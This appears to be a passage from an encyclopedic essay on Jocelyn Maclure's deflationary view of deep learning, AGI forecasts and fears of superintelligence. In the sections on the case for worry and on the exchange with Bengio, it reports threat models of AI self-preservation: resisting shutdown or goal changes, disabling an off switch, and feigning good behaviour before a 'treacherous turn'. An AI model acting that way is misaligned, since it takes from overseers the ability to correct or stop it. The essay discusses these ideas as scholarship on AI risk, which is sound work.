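# Jocelyn Maclure's deflationary view of deep learning and fears of superintelligence

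## The deep-learning boom and the fear of superintelligence before 2020

At the end of a decade of fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure published a four-page column, *The new AI spring* (Maclure, 2020). Maclure argued that the machine learning of the day lacked understanding and common sense, and so gave little support to hopes of human-level AI or to fears of machines that surpass and endanger their makers. In the subtitle, Maclure calls this "a deflationary view", meaning that expectations should come down to what the technology can do. The column appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020, in Curmudgeon Corner, the opinion section of the journal *AI & Society*.

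In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, rather than a few narrow ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. Neither existed in 2019. The systems behind the excitement were narrow, and most of them were built with a single technique, deep learning.

### How a neural network learns

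Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

A toy classifier that tells cats from dogs might receive only two numbers from each photograph, such as the brightness of two patches. For one photograph of a cat, the numbers are 1.0 and 0.5, and the weights happen to start at 0.2 and −1.2. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.2 × 1.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.4. A standard S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns that sum z into a probability of "cat", here 0.40. Because this is below one half, the classifier wrongly answers "dog". The right output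 was 1, so the error is 0.60.

The training rule now changes each weight in proportion to the error and to its input. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.30, to 0.50, and the second by 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.15, to −1.05. The classifier then gives 0.49 for the same picture. After one more correction it gives 0.57, which means "cat".

A real image classifier works on the same principle, but it takes in every pixel, has millions of weights in many layers, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error. What the network has learned about cats is spread across its weights and is not written in any line of the program.

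The same procedure explains why success at one task did not carry over to others. Training adjusts the weights to reduce one measure of error on one collection of examples. A network whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" will label a photograph of a bus as one or the other, and its engineers would have had to retrain it or build another to play chess or translate French. A network could also make odd mistakes within its own task. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributed much of this to shortcut learning, in which a network learns a statistical association that gives right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons. If most of the cats in the training photographs are on sofas, for example, the network may rely on the sofa and fail to recognize a cat in a field. Researchers also found that they could cause errors with changes to an image too small for a human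 to notice. Mitchell noted that transferring what a machine had learned to a new situation was still an open problem with its own research subfield.

### Springs and winters

People in the field speak of AI springs, periods of high expectations and funding, and of AI winters, the periods of disappointment that followed. Mitchell's history begins in 1958, when the *New York Times* reported on the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little simple perceptrons could compute. Official reviews in Britain and the United States in 1973 were scathing about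 the field's prospects, and both countries cut funding sharply.

A second AI spring began in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. They worked within their domain but failed on cases slightly outside it, because the specialists had relied on background knowledge that never got into the rules. By the end of the decade, another AI winter had begun. Mitchell, who received a PhD in 1990, recalls advice to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

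The deep-learning boom that began around 2010 owed more to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods than to changes in the idea of a neural network. In 2012 a deep network won the main annual contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Machine translation improved so much around 2015 that, according to a 2021 article in Prospect, Google's free service usually gave a serviceable result. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Another DeepMind system found winning strategies for old Atari video games. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, games suited the method because the score comes automatically and nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand.

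Talk of human-level AI returned with these results. Mitchell cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 whose median answer gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. In mid-2021, Mitchell argued that such forecasts rested on recurring fallacies. One is the assumption that narrow successes lie on a continuum with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another is judging difficulty by human standards, even though Go is hard for people and easy for machines, while charades was the reverse. Mitchell also blamed loose vocabulary (a "reading comprehension" benchmark tests only a limited form of that skill) and the assumption that intelligence does not need a body. Mitchell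 expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. These opinions were current and respectable around the time of Maclure's column, and its title places the 2010s in the same cycle.

### The case for worry

The fear of superintelligence is older than deep learning. The statistician I. J. Good set out its central idea in 1965: designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every such activity could design a still better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast this as an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. Simplified a little, it runs:

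1. There will be AI of human level before long.
2. If there is AI of human level, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon after be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

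For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces the first human-level AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction can't be improved in this way because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce smarter babies. Machine learning seems more promising, since one can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

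The third premise, which comes from Good, is that if each system can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers saw that this might fail. If a 10 percent gain led to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point rather than explode. Critics have since pursued this objection.

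Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* made the idea of a singularity popular, expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers measured intelligence wholly by behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a system could produce all the right outputs and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagreed but set the dispute aside, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

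A separate argument is needed to show that superintelligence would be dangerous, and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, supplied it. Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* and relied on them again in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Maclure cites. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve the goal of maximising the number of paperclips as well as any other. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its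 own survival. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

If a superintelligent system could also get control of the resources it wants, including people, catastrophe becomes a plausible default. The book also warns against taking comfort from an AI's good behaviour. In its example of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, developers give an AI the goal of making their sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, and each improvement makes it more satisfactory. Then it becomes capable enough to make the sponsor happy by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then, the record would have supported the rule that smarter AI is safer.

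Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had a similar worry. The title of *The Purpose Put into the Machine* (Russell, 2019) comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Russell observed that AI researchers study how to achieve objectives but have little to say about how to choose them. A system that optimises an objective may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme. For example, a system asked to reduce the acidity of the oceans might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere. An off switch would not solve the problem, because a machine cannot achieve its objective once it is off and so has a reason to disable the switch. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain what humans want. Such a machine has a reason to let a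 human switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that the machine is about to do something unwanted.

Russell also answered people who thought human-level AI impossible or remote. He compared those who thought it impossible to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the fuel will run out in time. His worry had never depended on when human-level AI would arrive. In an earlier article, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he had granted that it was still far off, and that nobody had a practical way for a machine to invent a useful new concept such as "electron".

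Maclure also cites two popular books. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), surveyed possible futures with superintelligent machines and urged immediate research into what could go wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), worried more about lost jobs and about authority passing from people to algorithms.

The arguments of Chalmers, Bostrom and Russell depend very little on deep learning. They concern agents that plan towards goals, and a classifier of cats and dogs does not plan. Linking the achievements of the 2010s to the danger required a forecast that such work would lead to general systems, and sceptics attacked that forecast.

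### Know-how without rules

Maclure draws on a sceptical tradition that goes back to Hubert Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traced the ambition of AI to Plato's demand that all real knowledge be expressible in explicit definitions that anyone could apply. A cook who goes by taste knows nothing by that standard, but Dreyfus thought the cook was the better model of human intelligence. Much of what people know is know-how that they cannot turn into a list of facts and instructions. Following rules also takes know-how, because someone has to judge when and how far a rule applies, and any further rule for making that judgement would itself have to be applied. People also see at once which features of a situation matter, whereas a computer that starts from isolated facts has to work out their relevance one by one. The AI programs of the time coped only where their designers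 had artificially limited the facts. Dreyfus attributed the human advantage largely to having a body and being at home in a world.

Dreyfus's claim was only about what one could do with a digital computer, a limit that later summaries tend to omit. He allowed that an artificial agent with a body might be possible in principle if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's.

Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules held up well. The longest test was Cyc, which had spent 35 years encoding common sense in logic when David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, reviewed it. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called the effort impressive but judged that it had still not produced a generally useful service, mainly because its sharply defined symbols never quite matched the human concepts they stood for. Gunning used "common sense" to mean the background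 knowledge that lets anyone tell whether an elephant fits through a doorway, or understand "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" without picturing a canyon in the air.

Deep learning is a different case. A neural network on a digital computer follows rules of arithmetic, like the one that moved the two weights above, but none of these rules describes a cat. When neural networks had a first revival in the 1980s, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) suggested that a child learns how liquids and solids behave without a theory of physics, by playing with them for years and picking up typical cases and responses. A network that learns from examples might do something similar, so the brothers exempted networks from the objection that they thought had defeated the older programs.

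They had another objection, though. An intelligent network must generalise from the examples it has learned, treating new cases of the same type in the same way. But any set of examples fits many patterns, so the examples alone don't settle what counts as the same type. People agree on the sensible pattern because they share needs, bodies and a culture. A designer can build in a preference for certain patterns, but then the network relies on the designer's good sense in that one context and has none of its own to apply in the next. They thought the common-sense problem might be "looming on the neural net horizon", and that neural networks were perhaps just getting "a deserved chance to fail".

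Chalmers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same concession. If Dreyfus's argument is against symbols and rules, and the brain may work by processes like those neural networks imitate, then the argument gives no reason to doubt that people can build a machine that uses those processes too.

The record of the 2010s did not settle which reading was right. Networks recognised faces and translated sentences without anyone having written down how, which rule-based programs had never managed, and Dreyfus's original argument did not count against this. But the networks also relied on shortcuts and failed outside their training data, which looked much like the trouble with generalisation that the Dreyfus brothers had foreseen. Gunning wrote in October 2018 that developers still had to train or program a system carefully for every situation, and that the lack of common sense was perhaps the greatest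 barrier between the narrow applications of the day and more general ones. Yet Gunning thought the problem was newly worth attacking, largely because of deep learning. Researchers at Facebook had trained a network on videos of small block towers, real and simulated, until it could accurately predict whether a tower would fall.

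## What Maclure argued in 2020 and said again after ChatGPT

*The new AI spring* takes up pages 747 to 750 of *AI & Society*. It appeared in Curmudgeon Corner, a column whose central question, according to the journal's editor, is "What is it to be human in the age of the AI machine?" Four pages leave little room for evidence, and Maclure cites only ten works. Five are by writers who take superintelligence seriously (Bostrom, Chalmers, Kurzweil, Russell and Tegmark). The only book-length case for scepticism is Dreyfus's, from 1972, and none of the ten works describes an experiment on a neural network. The column is a philosopher's judgement on a public debate, and its factual premise about machine learning needs support from other sources. Maclure looked up two of the works online on 29 August 2019, about nine months before OpenAI presented GPT-3, an early language model that could attempt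 many different tasks without retraining.

Maclure came to AI from moral and political philosophy. According to McGill University's *Jocelyn Maclure*, he wrote *Secularism and Freedom of Conscience* (2011) with the philosopher Charles Taylor, taught at Université Laval for 17 years before moving to McGill in 2021, and headed Quebec's Ethics in Science and Technology Commission from 2017 to 2024. A short biography, *Jocelyn Maclure*, also lists him as a member of the scientific committee of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI in 2017. So he was already working on how governments should regulate existing AI when he played down superintelligence in 2019.

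### The argument in steps

The full argument has six steps. "Stated" marks claims that Maclure makes in the column, and "reconstructed" marks links that the argument needs and that his later writings suggest.

1. The progress behind the new AI spring comes from machine learning, which picks up statistical regularities in its training data. (Reconstructed)
2. Systems of this kind lack understanding and common sense. (Stated)
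3. General intelligence requires understanding and common sense. (Reconstructed)
4. So the progress gives little support to hopes of human-level AI. (Stated)
5. A machine could escape human control and endanger humanity only if it had general intelligence. (Reconstructed)
6. So the progress gives little support to the fear of superintelligence either. (Stated)

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on the meaning of "understanding", which has two common senses. The first is competence. A cook understands a recipe in this sense if she can draw the right conclusions from it and cope when the oven breaks. The second is a grasp of meaning, an inner state that correct performance does not guarantee. In a 1950 paper that Maclure cites, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by how they perform in conversation, which is a test of competence.

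If understanding is competence, step 3 is close to true by definition, because AGI has to match people at most cognitive tasks and many of those require common sense. The argument then depends entirely on step 2, which is an empirical claim. If understanding is an inner grasp of meaning, no test result can refute step 2, but step 3 becomes doubtful, because a machine might match people at every task without that grasp. Chalmers would count such a machine as intelligent. An argument that used "understanding" in one sense at step 2 and in the other at step 3 would prove nothing. The competence version has the better chance of reaching Maclure's conclusion, but new systems can overturn it.

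Steps 4 and 6 are claims about evidence. Maclure has to show only that the successes of machine learning are no reason to expect superintelligence, not that it is impossible. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't address other reasons for expecting superintelligence. Chalmers's arguments from the brain and from evolution, for instance, do not depend on machine learning. Someone persuaded by them could accept everything Maclure says about deep learning and still expect superintelligence, perhaps later and by another method.

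How much the argument rules out therefore depends on what is supposed to lack understanding. There are at least three candidates, and each needs a different kind of support.

| What cannot produce general intelligence | What the claim needs | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The methods of 2019 | Failures of the systems of that time | A later system that succeeds |
| Deep learning in principle | A reason why training on examples can never supply the missing ability | A deep-learning system that has the ability |
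| Machines as such | A theory that ties intelligence to life, or to something else no machine has | A machine of any design that has general intelligence, or a better theory |

The column's title ties it to the boom of the 2010s, which favours the most modest reading. But a claim about the methods of 2019 is little guide to those of 2029, and the people who feared superintelligence were mostly talking about later decades. To calm that fear, Maclure needs at least the claim about deep learning in principle, and some reason to think that nothing better will replace it. He touches on all three readings in later statements, with varying confidence.

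### "Deflationary yet cautionary"

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Maclure gave a lecture at the University of Bonn on what he now called a "deflationary yet cautionary view". In the abstract (Maclure, 2023, in *AI Ethics*), he was deflationary about the future development of AI and the moral status of advanced systems. He urged caution because, he wrote, the "narrow and limited machine learning algorithms that we currently have" were already doing serious damage in some important areas of life, and he gave generative AI such as ChatGPT as his example.

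This wording concerns present systems, but it stretches the word "narrow". In 2019 a narrow system was one built for a single task, like the classifier of cats and dogs. ChatGPT could translate, summarise, write simple programs and hold a conversation, all with the same weights. One can still call it narrow because it fell well short of human versatility, but then the word only means "not yet general". Calling ChatGPT narrow in that sense gives no independent reason to think that general systems are far off.

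Maclure gave a fuller account in an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. After a panel in Montreal on 14 August 2023, the organisers invited the speakers to answer seven questions in writing. The answers appeared in April 2024 in *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* by Bengio, Lequesne and colleagues (2024). In an opening essay, Bengio wrote that he and his fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level. He now thought it possible within two decades, or even a few years. He expected digital hardware to give such systems intellectual advantages over people. The simplest catastrophe he could describe begins when people give a powerful AI the central goal of preserving itself, which would include preventing anyone from turning it off.

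Maclure disagreed, writing that recent progress does not justify the belief that a superintelligence beyond human control is imminent, or even likely. He saw no good reason to believe that inorganic entities without a will of their own would try to dominate human civilisation and be able to. He granted that this position needs an argument, and he sketched one when the organisers asked whether AI could surpass humans.

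Maclure's argument starts from the premise that animal intelligence is the product of a long evolution that allowed organisms to adapt and reproduce. He thought it quite plausible that some of the properties people associate with intelligence cannot arise in inorganic matter, without the cells that keep an organism alive. He added that human cognition involves desires, emotions and intuitions as well as reasoning, and common sense as well as rationality. He also appealed to theories in cognitive science that explain thinking through the body, its surroundings and its actions, rather than through computation alone. In his view, even giving an AI a robot body or an avatar in a virtual world might not close the gap between an artefact and a living thing. Maclure insists that one can doubt AGI and still be a thorough materialist.

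This claim is about machines in general, and it goes well beyond what an image classifier's errors could support. It also goes a little further than Dreyfus, who did not rule out every artificial agent. Maclure offers it only as a possibility, and he calls all the theories in this area speculative, though not equally plausible.

The evolutionary premise supports the other side at least as well, and Chalmers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history. Before computers, everything known to be intelligent was alive, so the historical record cannot show whether intelligence requires life. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether large language models have mental states, contains a general form of this objection. Ruling out a mental capacity because of a system's origin requires a strong claim about which causal history or function the capacity needs, as well as concrete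 evidence that the system lacks it, and both are in dispute.

Feeling and desire are the properties that most plausibly depend on living cells, but Bostrom's argument requires only skill at prediction and planning. Maclure's biological point counts against Bostrom only if that skill also depends on life, and Maclure gives no separate reason to think it does.

Bengio saw nothing in neuroscience or AI research to suggest that human intelligence is an upper limit. Yet he too thought a singularity implausible, because many computational problems are intractable for any system with limited computing power. He and Maclure disagreed about whether machines would pass the human level, which is all that Bengio's worry requires. The organisers concluded that the disagreement over loss of control came partly from different views of what AI can do and what human intelligence is.

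### What to do about the AI that exists

Maclure's warnings concern how AI is used and have little to do with whether it has understanding or common sense. In his exchange with Bengio and colleagues, he distinguished harms from automating decisions, such as unlawful discrimination and privacy breaches without ill intent, from harms from malicious use, such as disinformation. He wanted binding law for both. He called robust state intervention the only realistic approach. This would include taxing the large web companies to support the media, artists and others hit hard by the digital economy. He also wanted cities, provinces and countries to act without waiting for an international agreement.

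By then Maclure had published a chapter with Stuart Russell, one of the people whose fears he doubted. McGill University lists the chapter, "AI For Humanity: The Global Challenges", under 2021. That was two years after the column, so their disagreement over superintelligence did not stop them from writing together about AI policy.

Most of his later work is about institutions. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) say they think the many voluntary codes of AI ethics have failed to improve what AI organisations do. They argue that changing how these organisations make decisions is better than trying to instil principles in individual engineers. They also think legal rules are necessary, because such rules give organisations a motive and help to settle what a vague principle such as fairness demands. They returned to the subject in a French book chapter, which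 McGill University's *New Publication* (2026) announced in February.

Maclure could be right about all of this and wrong about AGI, or the reverse. He used the independence of the two questions to make the political point that a person can worry a great deal about present AI without believing in future superintelligence. But their independence also means that the harms of present systems are no evidence against the danger of later ones.

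### Language models in June 2024

On 6 June 2024 Maclure gave a talk in Montreal on large language models (LLMs), deep-learning systems that learn to predict text and usually receive further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In the abstract (UQAM, *The Epistemology and Ethics of LLMs*, 2024), he called LLMs impressive and allowed that they can extend human thinking and serve as virtual assistants. But he wrote that they have "the same basic limitations as other deep learning-based systems", mainly that they still have trouble generalising accurately outside their training distribution, that is, to cases that differ in kind from the training data. As evidence he gave their stubborn tendency to confabulate, or confidently produce false statements. He concluded that LLMs do not bring AGI significantly closer and "as a consequence" do not by themselves pose an existential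 risk.

Here the claim is about deep learning as a method, because a weakness that LLMs share with image classifiers presumably comes from what the two have in common. This version is also the most useful for testing the view, because researchers can measure failure on unfamiliar cases, whereas the column's "understanding" could mean either competence or a grasp of meaning.

Confabulation is a less direct sign of poor generalisation than Maclure's abstract suggests. A model that has learned to add three-digit numbers but gets ten-digit sums wrong has failed to extend a rule to new cases. But no rule would give a model the birthplace of a minor poet who hardly appears in its training data. The model produces a likely-sounding town because biographies usually name a town at that point. It lacks a fact, and its mistake is to answer anyway. Examiners do not conclude that a student who bluffs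 in the same way understands nothing.

Maclure could reply that a system that understood its subject would notice where its knowledge ended, as a good student knows when she is bluffing. A model that answers just as confidently beyond that point has failed in the kind of unfamiliar situation he is talking about. That reply seems fair, but it makes the evidence a matter of degree. If models became better at declining questions they could not answer, the evidence for the limitation would weaken, whether or not the limitation itself had shrunk. Ten-digit sums and other new kinds of problem are a better test of that limitation than questions about poets' birthplaces.

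A more general objection applies to any inference from failures to a missing capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* calls attempts to debunk LLMs' mental capacities by pointing out how easily their performance breaks down the "Robustness Strategy". It argues that these attempts are weak because they rely on substantive assumptions about what mental states are and how much evidence shows general competence or its absence. People also make systematic mistakes, and we don't take optical illusions as proof that humans cannot see. The objection weakens the claim that LLMs have no understanding at all more than it weakens Maclure's forecast. The forecast holds if the failures are frequent and serious enough to keep LLMs from doing most of what people do, and if they persist as the models improve.

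Two qualifications make the abstract more modest than it first appears. With "significantly closer", Maclure allows for some progress towards AGI. With "by themselves", he leaves room for danger from LLMs as parts of larger systems, or in the hands of people who mean harm. He is bolder with "as a consequence", which claims that there is no existential risk because there is no general intelligence. Step 5 had to supply that link for the column, but here Maclure states it himself. He gives no argument for it in the abstract, and people who fear AI for other reasons would not accept it.

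The rest of the abstract concerns other dangers: loss of skills, disinformation, manipulation and alienation. He thought these risks, and the way LLMs extend human thinking, were reasons to care about genuine human control over AI. He had called ChatGPT a *baratineur*, a smooth talker, in the title of a newspaper piece that appears in McGill University's *Op-eds, Interviews and Articles*.

### The moral status of machines

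The column also covers the debate over what people might owe to machines. Maclure cites a 2019 essay by the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel, whose title is their thesis: "AIs should have the same ethical protections as animals". This question is separate from that of superintelligence. A mouse doesn't threaten civilisation, but most people think it wrong to torture one because it can suffer. A machine might likewise deserve protection long before it reached human-level intelligence, or not deserve it even after surpassing every human.

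In the Bonn abstract, Maclure is deflationary about two things, one of which is the moral status of advanced AI. His remarks about living cells support this position better than they support his doubts about superintelligence. If feeling depends on being alive, a computer program has no welfare to protect, however well it plans or talks. Test scores hardly matter here, since a sceptic about machine feeling already expects programs to perform well without it. The premise about cells is no better established than it was in the argument about superintelligence, but here it addresses the property at issue. Maclure was still discussing the question in March 2025, when he joined a roundtable at McGill titled "Should We Worry About the Welfare of AI?", according to McGill University's *New Publication* (2025).

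### Reception

No published reply to the column is known. The exchange with Bengio comes closest to a debate with an opponent, but Bengio was setting out his own fears there rather than answering the column. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses arguments of a similar type, but the deflationism it targets is the denial that LLMs have minds, not doubt about where AI is heading.

Maclure's latest dated statement on AGI and existential risk is the Montreal abstract of June 2024, in which he held that the LLMs of the time could not, by themselves, lead to human extinction. McGill University's list of his public work also includes an undated interview titled "L'IA pourrait-elle mener à l'extinction de l'humanité?" (Could AI lead to the extinction of humanity?).

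## Whether language models acquired the missing common sense and generality

### What specialists found missing in 2020

Many specialists shared Maclure's doubts at the time. In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 researchers together named 40 limitations that kept deep learning from human-level AI. Most worked in machine learning and computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Their list included common sense, the ability to apply what a system had learned in one domain to another, grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning, estimating one's own uncertainty and conscious perception.

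The interviewer looked for a variety of arguments rather than a representative sample, so the list doesn't show how common each opinion was. All 25 interviewees thought deep learning was useful, but they disagreed about whether more data and computing power would close the gaps. The optimists thought that reasoning and planning might emerge in larger networks, while the pessimists thought that essential insights were still missing.

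Language models showed a command of grammar almost at once. GPT-3 appeared a few months after the last interviews and wrote fluent English on nearly any subject. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) doubted that LLMs had humanlike concepts, but even they granted, in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, that LLMs had an extraordinary command of linguistic form. Common sense took longer to establish, partly because nobody had a good way to test for it.

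### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known attempt was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", where "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container too small. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so that a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" does no better than chance.

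*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a 2016 competition. One language model reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another reached 90.1 percent that November. So in the year the column went online, language models beat the standard test of the ability that Maclure found missing.

The test's defeat is weaker evidence against Maclure than it looks. Two of the test's developers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the paper on its defeat, which concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence. The schemas' writers had also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve from word statistics, such as one in which a racecar goes "fast",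 but *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that a few got through. It also cites experiments in which models made mistakes after the tense was changed or a word was replaced with a synonym, changes that do not affect what a person knows about trophies and suitcases.

Researchers later designed tests to avoid these leaks. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues' *INTUIT* uses a program to generate new stories that call for physical and social common sense. The 147 human participants generally did better than the four OpenAI models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini. Those models are well out of date, and three of the four were small versions, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The original schemas don't help either, because models had already scored above 90 percent on them in 2019, which leaves little room to distinguish today's leading models.

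Levesque had meanwhile moved to a broader idea of common sense. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) define it as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively in pursuing ordinary practical goals, so just knowing that a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow isn't enough. Common sense comes into play when a routine breaks down and a person has to explain the surprise quickly or decide what to do next. They wrote that arguably no AI system had ever had a serious amount of it. Their definition implies that researchers should test for common sense by watching how a system pursues a goal when things go wrong, rather than by giving it a quiz.

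### Puzzles of a new kind

In 2024 Maclure made a more specific complaint, that LLMs generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, address this directly. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after" grid. For example, each "before" grid might contain several shapes, and each "after" grid might keep only the largest, repainted in the colour of the smallest. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to fill in the "after" grid cell by cell. The solver is not told the rule, and the next task has a different one.

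The Dreyfus brothers had predicted trouble at just this point. A few examples fit many rules (for example, perhaps the surviving shape was always the leftmost), and the solver has to find the one that people consider sensible.

ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
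|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

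The early scores come from "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). The later scores come from two newsletter posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" and "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

The March 2026 result supports Maclure. People could solve all the new games, but models that could already write software made almost no progress on them. The models failed on cases that differ in kind from their training data. But this failure lasted about eight months, and a limitation inherent in deep learning should have lasted longer.

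There are reasons to discount the later scores. Once a test is public, developers can train their models on similar games, which makes the test more familiar. Astra also gained about 30 points from the adapted setup, so much of its score depended on what engineers had built around the model. The setup can't explain Fable's 79 percent, but practice on similar games might explain part of it, though it is hard to say how much. The next new type of test should help clarify this. If the models available then start near zero again, Maclure's complaint will still have some merit.

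### Longer tasks and a new theorem

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

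Most of the tasks involve software, which is a small part of ordinary life, but they come closer than a quiz to what Brachman and Levesque had in mind. A three-day job rarely goes to plan, and whoever does it has to notice when something has broken and find a way around it.

The exact figure is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

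The most striking case is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with the company's model, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

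Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one. The training data may have contained more than a century of work on the problem, and the proof may not differ in kind from that work. But human mathematicians also start from the literature, and few of them would count as generalising if they had to produce something different in kind. Alpöge's part matters more, because by Alpöge's own account a human guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose its own line of research, but very good evidence that learning regularities from data, which is how Maclure describes machine learning, can lead to mathematics that no human had managed.

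### How often models guess

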